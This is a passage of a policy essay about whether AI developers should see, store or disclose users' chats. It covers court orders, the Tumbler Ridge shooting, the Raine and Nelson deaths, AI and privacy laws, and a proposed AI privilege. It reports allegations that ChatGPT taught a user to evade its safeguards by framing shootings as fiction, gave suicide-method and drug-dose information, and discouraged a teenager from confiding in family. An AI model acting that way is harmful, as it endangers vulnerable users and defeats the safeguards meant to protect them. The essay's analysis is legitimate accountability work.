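A court might instead order a developer to start recording. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find pirated films, to preserve visitor data that its servers held only briefly in memory. The site had never logged this data, though it easily could have. It blocked American visitors rather than start logging them.

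To obey such an order, Meta would have to release new software, which would leave an entry in Cloudflare's public log. The order would therefore expose only future conversations, and it would be hard to keep secret for long.

American courts have not settled whether they can force a company to weaken its product. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. The British government has a clearer power to demand technical changes, and can do so in secret. In February 2025, after press reports of such a demand, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain. A government can therefore push a company to withdraw a private service even if it can't obtain old conversations from the company.

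### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she set up another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI's software had flagged her conversations for violent content, and employees then reviewed them. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

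The lawsuits dispute how the company reached that decision. British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that OpenAI's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Survivors allege a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). Some of the suits blame the company's global affairs team, which handles its political relations. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

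Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims after the latest group joined. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province replied that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

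Later in February OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules for referrals. A case could now qualify even if the user had not named a target, a method or a time. The company said it would have reported the banned account under the new rules, and promised the Canadian police a direct contact. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

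This is the strongest case for letting a developer read conversations. The monitoring worked about eight months before the attack, and people had time to act on it. If the assistant had been sealed and reported nothing, nobody at OpenAI would have had a decision to make. British Columbia also claims that one telephone call could have prevented the deaths, which is much harder to establish. The police already knew of Van Rootselaar's mental-health crises and had once removed guns from the home. A referral might have led them to take a known risk more seriously, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

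The case also shows that stored chats are of limited use in holding a company to account. OpenAI refused the province's request for the conversations, then fought in court to keep them sealed. The federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley did not order their release until 3 December 2026, almost ten months after the shooting. They are due to become public on 8 December, without the parts about making explosives and other weapons.

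OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing RCMP investigation. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. Resolving that issue requires the text of the conversations. Mother Jones magazine has reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. A count of flagged messages would not have revealed that.

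### The deaths of Adam Raine and Samuel Nelson

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations.

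OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms by getting around its protections. Both sides rely on the record of his chats. Without it, his parents could hardly have brought the case, and OpenAI could not have shown how often ChatGPT directed him to help.

Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an overdose in May 2025. SFGate, a San Francisco news site, examined his chat history and reported that he had asked ChatGPT about drugs for about 18 months. ChatGPT often refused at first but later gave him advice on doses, which his family's lawsuit blames for his death. This gradual change would be almost impossible to prove from a single surviving answer.

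In both cases the family could read the history because it was still in the user's account. Chan (2026) reports in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* that Incognito Chat messages are not saved by default and disappear when the user leaves the session. Neither a parent who opened the phone afterwards nor Meta would find the messages.

Alan Woodward, the Surrey cybersecurity expert who warned about accountability, told the BBC that "you are placing a great deal of trust in the AI". The BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished, goes further, saying that if neither the user nor Meta can retrieve a chat, nobody could find evidence of whether the chat had led to harm or death.

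Even without a record of the conversation, investigators could test the model. If they knew which version the person who died had used, they could put similar questions to it thousands of times and measure how often it gave dangerous answers. This could show that the product was defective, but not that it gave that person a dangerous answer. The test also requires Meta to keep the old weights and let outsiders run them.

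### Whether the law permits a developer not to know

No general law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to read its users' conversations. The main AI laws require companies to prepare for incidents and report those they learn about, but not to search every chat for them.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to record. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to log events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. A general assistant is not normally high-risk, but it could become so if a company used it to rank applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for most high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

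Even for high-risk systems, the logs must record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the article does not explicitly require them to contain every word of a conversation. A sealed machine might record that it received a request, that a safety check failed and which version of the model was running. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the provider's control, and it is unclear whether that includes logs in a sealed machine that the provider owns but cannot open.

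The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models, whose providers must track and report serious incidents. These can include a death that a model caused indirectly. The EU's code of practice for these models suggests looking for incidents in police reports, news coverage and social media, and it mentions privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor a model after release. A developer can do all of this without reading chats, and would find a death that reached the newspapers but probably miss one that nobody connected with the assistant.

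California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. This duty mostly covers catastrophic incidents, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall well below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours, but it too concerns incidents that a developer has some reason to believe have occurred.

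SB 53 also requires a developer to publish how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. A developer that could not observe how people used its most capable model would need a credible explanation of how it would learn of an incident. Relying on news reports might not satisfy a regulator if the danger was a pathogen.

New York requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243 has a similar rule. From July 2027, it also requires companies to report each year how many such referrals they made, without including information that identifies users.

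A sealed assistant could comply with these laws. A classifier inside the machine could detect the danger, the model could give the user a helpline number, and a counter could add one to the yearly total. If the company added a little noise to protect individuals, the total would be off by a few, and SB 243 does not specify whether that is acceptable. SB 243 might not apply to Incognito Chat, since it covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several interactions, and Incognito Chat does not retain conversations.

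American law on child abuse images makes the same distinction between knowing and searching. A company must report such material once it knows about it, but the statute expressly does not require it to monitor its users or look for the material. This shows that legislators can require reports without requiring surveillance, though they could also require both.

Negligence law is less predictable. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer with sealed machines could much more easily argue that it could not have known. If courts hold companies liable for ignoring what their staff read, but never for failing to read, developers will have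 a financial reason to stop reading users' conversations.

Being unable to see conversations would not protect a developer from every claim. The Raine family also argues that ChatGPT was defectively designed, and a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous product without knowing who bought it. A court could ask whether a careful company would have released that model if nobody could review its conversations. It might decide that this was reasonable for a text-only assistant that reliably refuses harmful requests, but not for a chatbot marketed to lonely teenagers. No court has settled when a developer exercises reasonable care by building a system that prevents it from observing users.

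### Rights that require a name

The GDPR gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and, in many cases, to have it erased. A company cannot meet either request if it cannot tell which records belong to the person asking. Veale, Binns and Ausloos argue in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* that some privacy measures therefore protect confidentiality but reduce people's control over their data.

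In a trial in late 2016, Transport for London recorded over 500 million connection requests from phones at 54 Underground stations, replacing each phone's hardware address with a scrambled code. When someone asked for the data under freedom of information law, Transport for London refused because matching the records with other data might identify passengers. This concern was reasonable, since four points in place and time are enough to single out most people in such a dataset.

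An attacker can guess who a record belongs to, use illegally obtained databases and accept some mistakes, but an honest company needs more certainty. If it answered a request by guessing, it might send one passenger's movements to another, which would usually break the same law it was trying to obey. The company therefore doesn't answer the request, and the passenger remains at risk. Veale and colleagues stress that this is a problem even when companies don't intend it.

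Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company does not have to collect extra information just to identify people who might exercise their data rights. If it can show that it cannot identify them, most of those rights no longer apply unless the person supplies information that lets the company identify them.

The conflict is greatest for assistants that store conversations after removing the account number, as Google does with reviewed chats. The man with the blood test could not have such a copy erased, even though anyone who read it might still recognise him.

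A sealed assistant that keeps no text avoids most of this conflict because there is nothing to erase, but web search is an exception. A query that leaves Meta's sealed machine reaches an ordinary server without the user's name, so a user whose query named his harbour might have no way to get it deleted. A company could let the phone keep a random receipt number for each query, which the user could present later to have the query erased. This resembles the parallel systems that Veale and colleagues recommend for honouring rights. The receipts would have to stay on the phone, since a central list would link the queries to the user again.

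### Records in the user's hands

The user could keep the only record of a conversation. WhatsApp's optional reports, which users can export, are a limited version of this. If Meta AI told someone to take a dangerous dose, they could give the report to a doctor, a journalist or a lawyer without Meta's permission.

These reports would also make mass disclosure much harder. The New York Times could demand 20 million conversations from OpenAI because OpenAI held them all. If each user held their own, the newspaper would have to demand them from each user separately and explain to a judge why that user's chats mattered.

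The reports do not yet prove what the assistant wrote, because Meta's signature covers only the software. If the sealed machine also signed each exchange, it could record the date too, since Meta already gives these machines a clock that the host cannot influence.

A signed record of one answer can still mislead, because a user might present the alarming reply and leave out the twenty that urged them to see a doctor. Each signature could include the digest of the previous one to make such gaps visible, though the user could still hide whole conversations. A blackmailer could also use a signed record, so users should be able to choose whether to create one.

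That choice can leave families without evidence when the user has died. A teenager in crisis is unlikely to have turned on reports in case of a future lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *29-Year-Old Died by Suicide After Turning to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the family of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, learned only afterwards that she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist". They could find out because a history existed, but with reports off by default, most families in their position would find nothing.

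Turning reports on by default would help those families but would expose people who share a home with someone they fear. A compromise would be to encrypt the record on the phone and let the user name a person who can open it after their death. Apple offers something similar for iCloud data, which a chosen contact can request with an access key and a death certificate. A user could name a sister instead of a parent, or nobody. A company could also make the record the default for minors, who are the subject of several of these lawsuits, but many teenagers would then avoid the questions they most need to ask.

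User-held records work worst when the user is the wrongdoer. Someone planning an attack will turn off recording or delete the records. The police might seize the phone and recover something, but nobody would have been warned beforehand. Courts can penalize a defendant who destroys evidence, but that doesn't deter someone who expects to die. For Tumbler Ridge, a user-held record probably could not have replaced one held by OpenAI. For Raine and Nelson, it could have served nearly as well if it existed and the family could open it.

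### A legal privilege for conversations with an AI

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Altman proposed an "AI privilege" that would give conversations with an assistant protection like that of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. No such privilege exists, and IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) reports that chatbot conversations increasingly turn up in American court cases.

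In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a criminal defendant could not withhold documents he had prepared with Claude. Two of the reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users wrote. If the developer could not see what users wrote, the second reason would be weaker, but the first would still apply.

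The best argument for a privilege is that people already use assistants as they would use a counsellor. In 1996 the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy because patients will not speak freely if a court might hear what they said. The man with the blood test may need honest advice about his drinking just as much, and may have no therapist. But a therapist has training, a licence and professional duties, including in many places a duty to act when a patient threatens someone. Extending the privilege to assistants without such duties would give developers a benefit that doctors and lawyers get only by taking on professional obligations.

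Much would depend on who could invoke the privilege. If it belonged to the user, it would normally pass to the person managing their estate when the user died, so a family like the Raines could waive it. A developer that could also invoke it could use its customers' privacy to hide its own failures. This is a realistic concern. In the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge logs, OpenAI argued for secrecy on privacy grounds although, as Corley observed, no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. A privilege that belonged only to the user would also need an exception for cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the user is a killer and her victims want the chats.

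OpenAI also invoked the Stored Communications Act, which restricts how companies that carry or store electronic messages disclose them. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her decision concerned sealing in one group of cases, so other courts may decide differently. But the Act fits an assistant awkwardly, because it generally lets the intended recipient of a message consent to disclosure, and an assistant's messages are received by the developer's own machine.

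A legal privilege for conversations with an AI assistant would protect the copy on the user's own phone, which sealed hardware cannot do. People could then keep a record of what an assistant told them without creating evidence that an employer or an opponent in court could demand. The privilege would not make the system non-observable, because the developer could still read every conversation, train on it or have it stolen.
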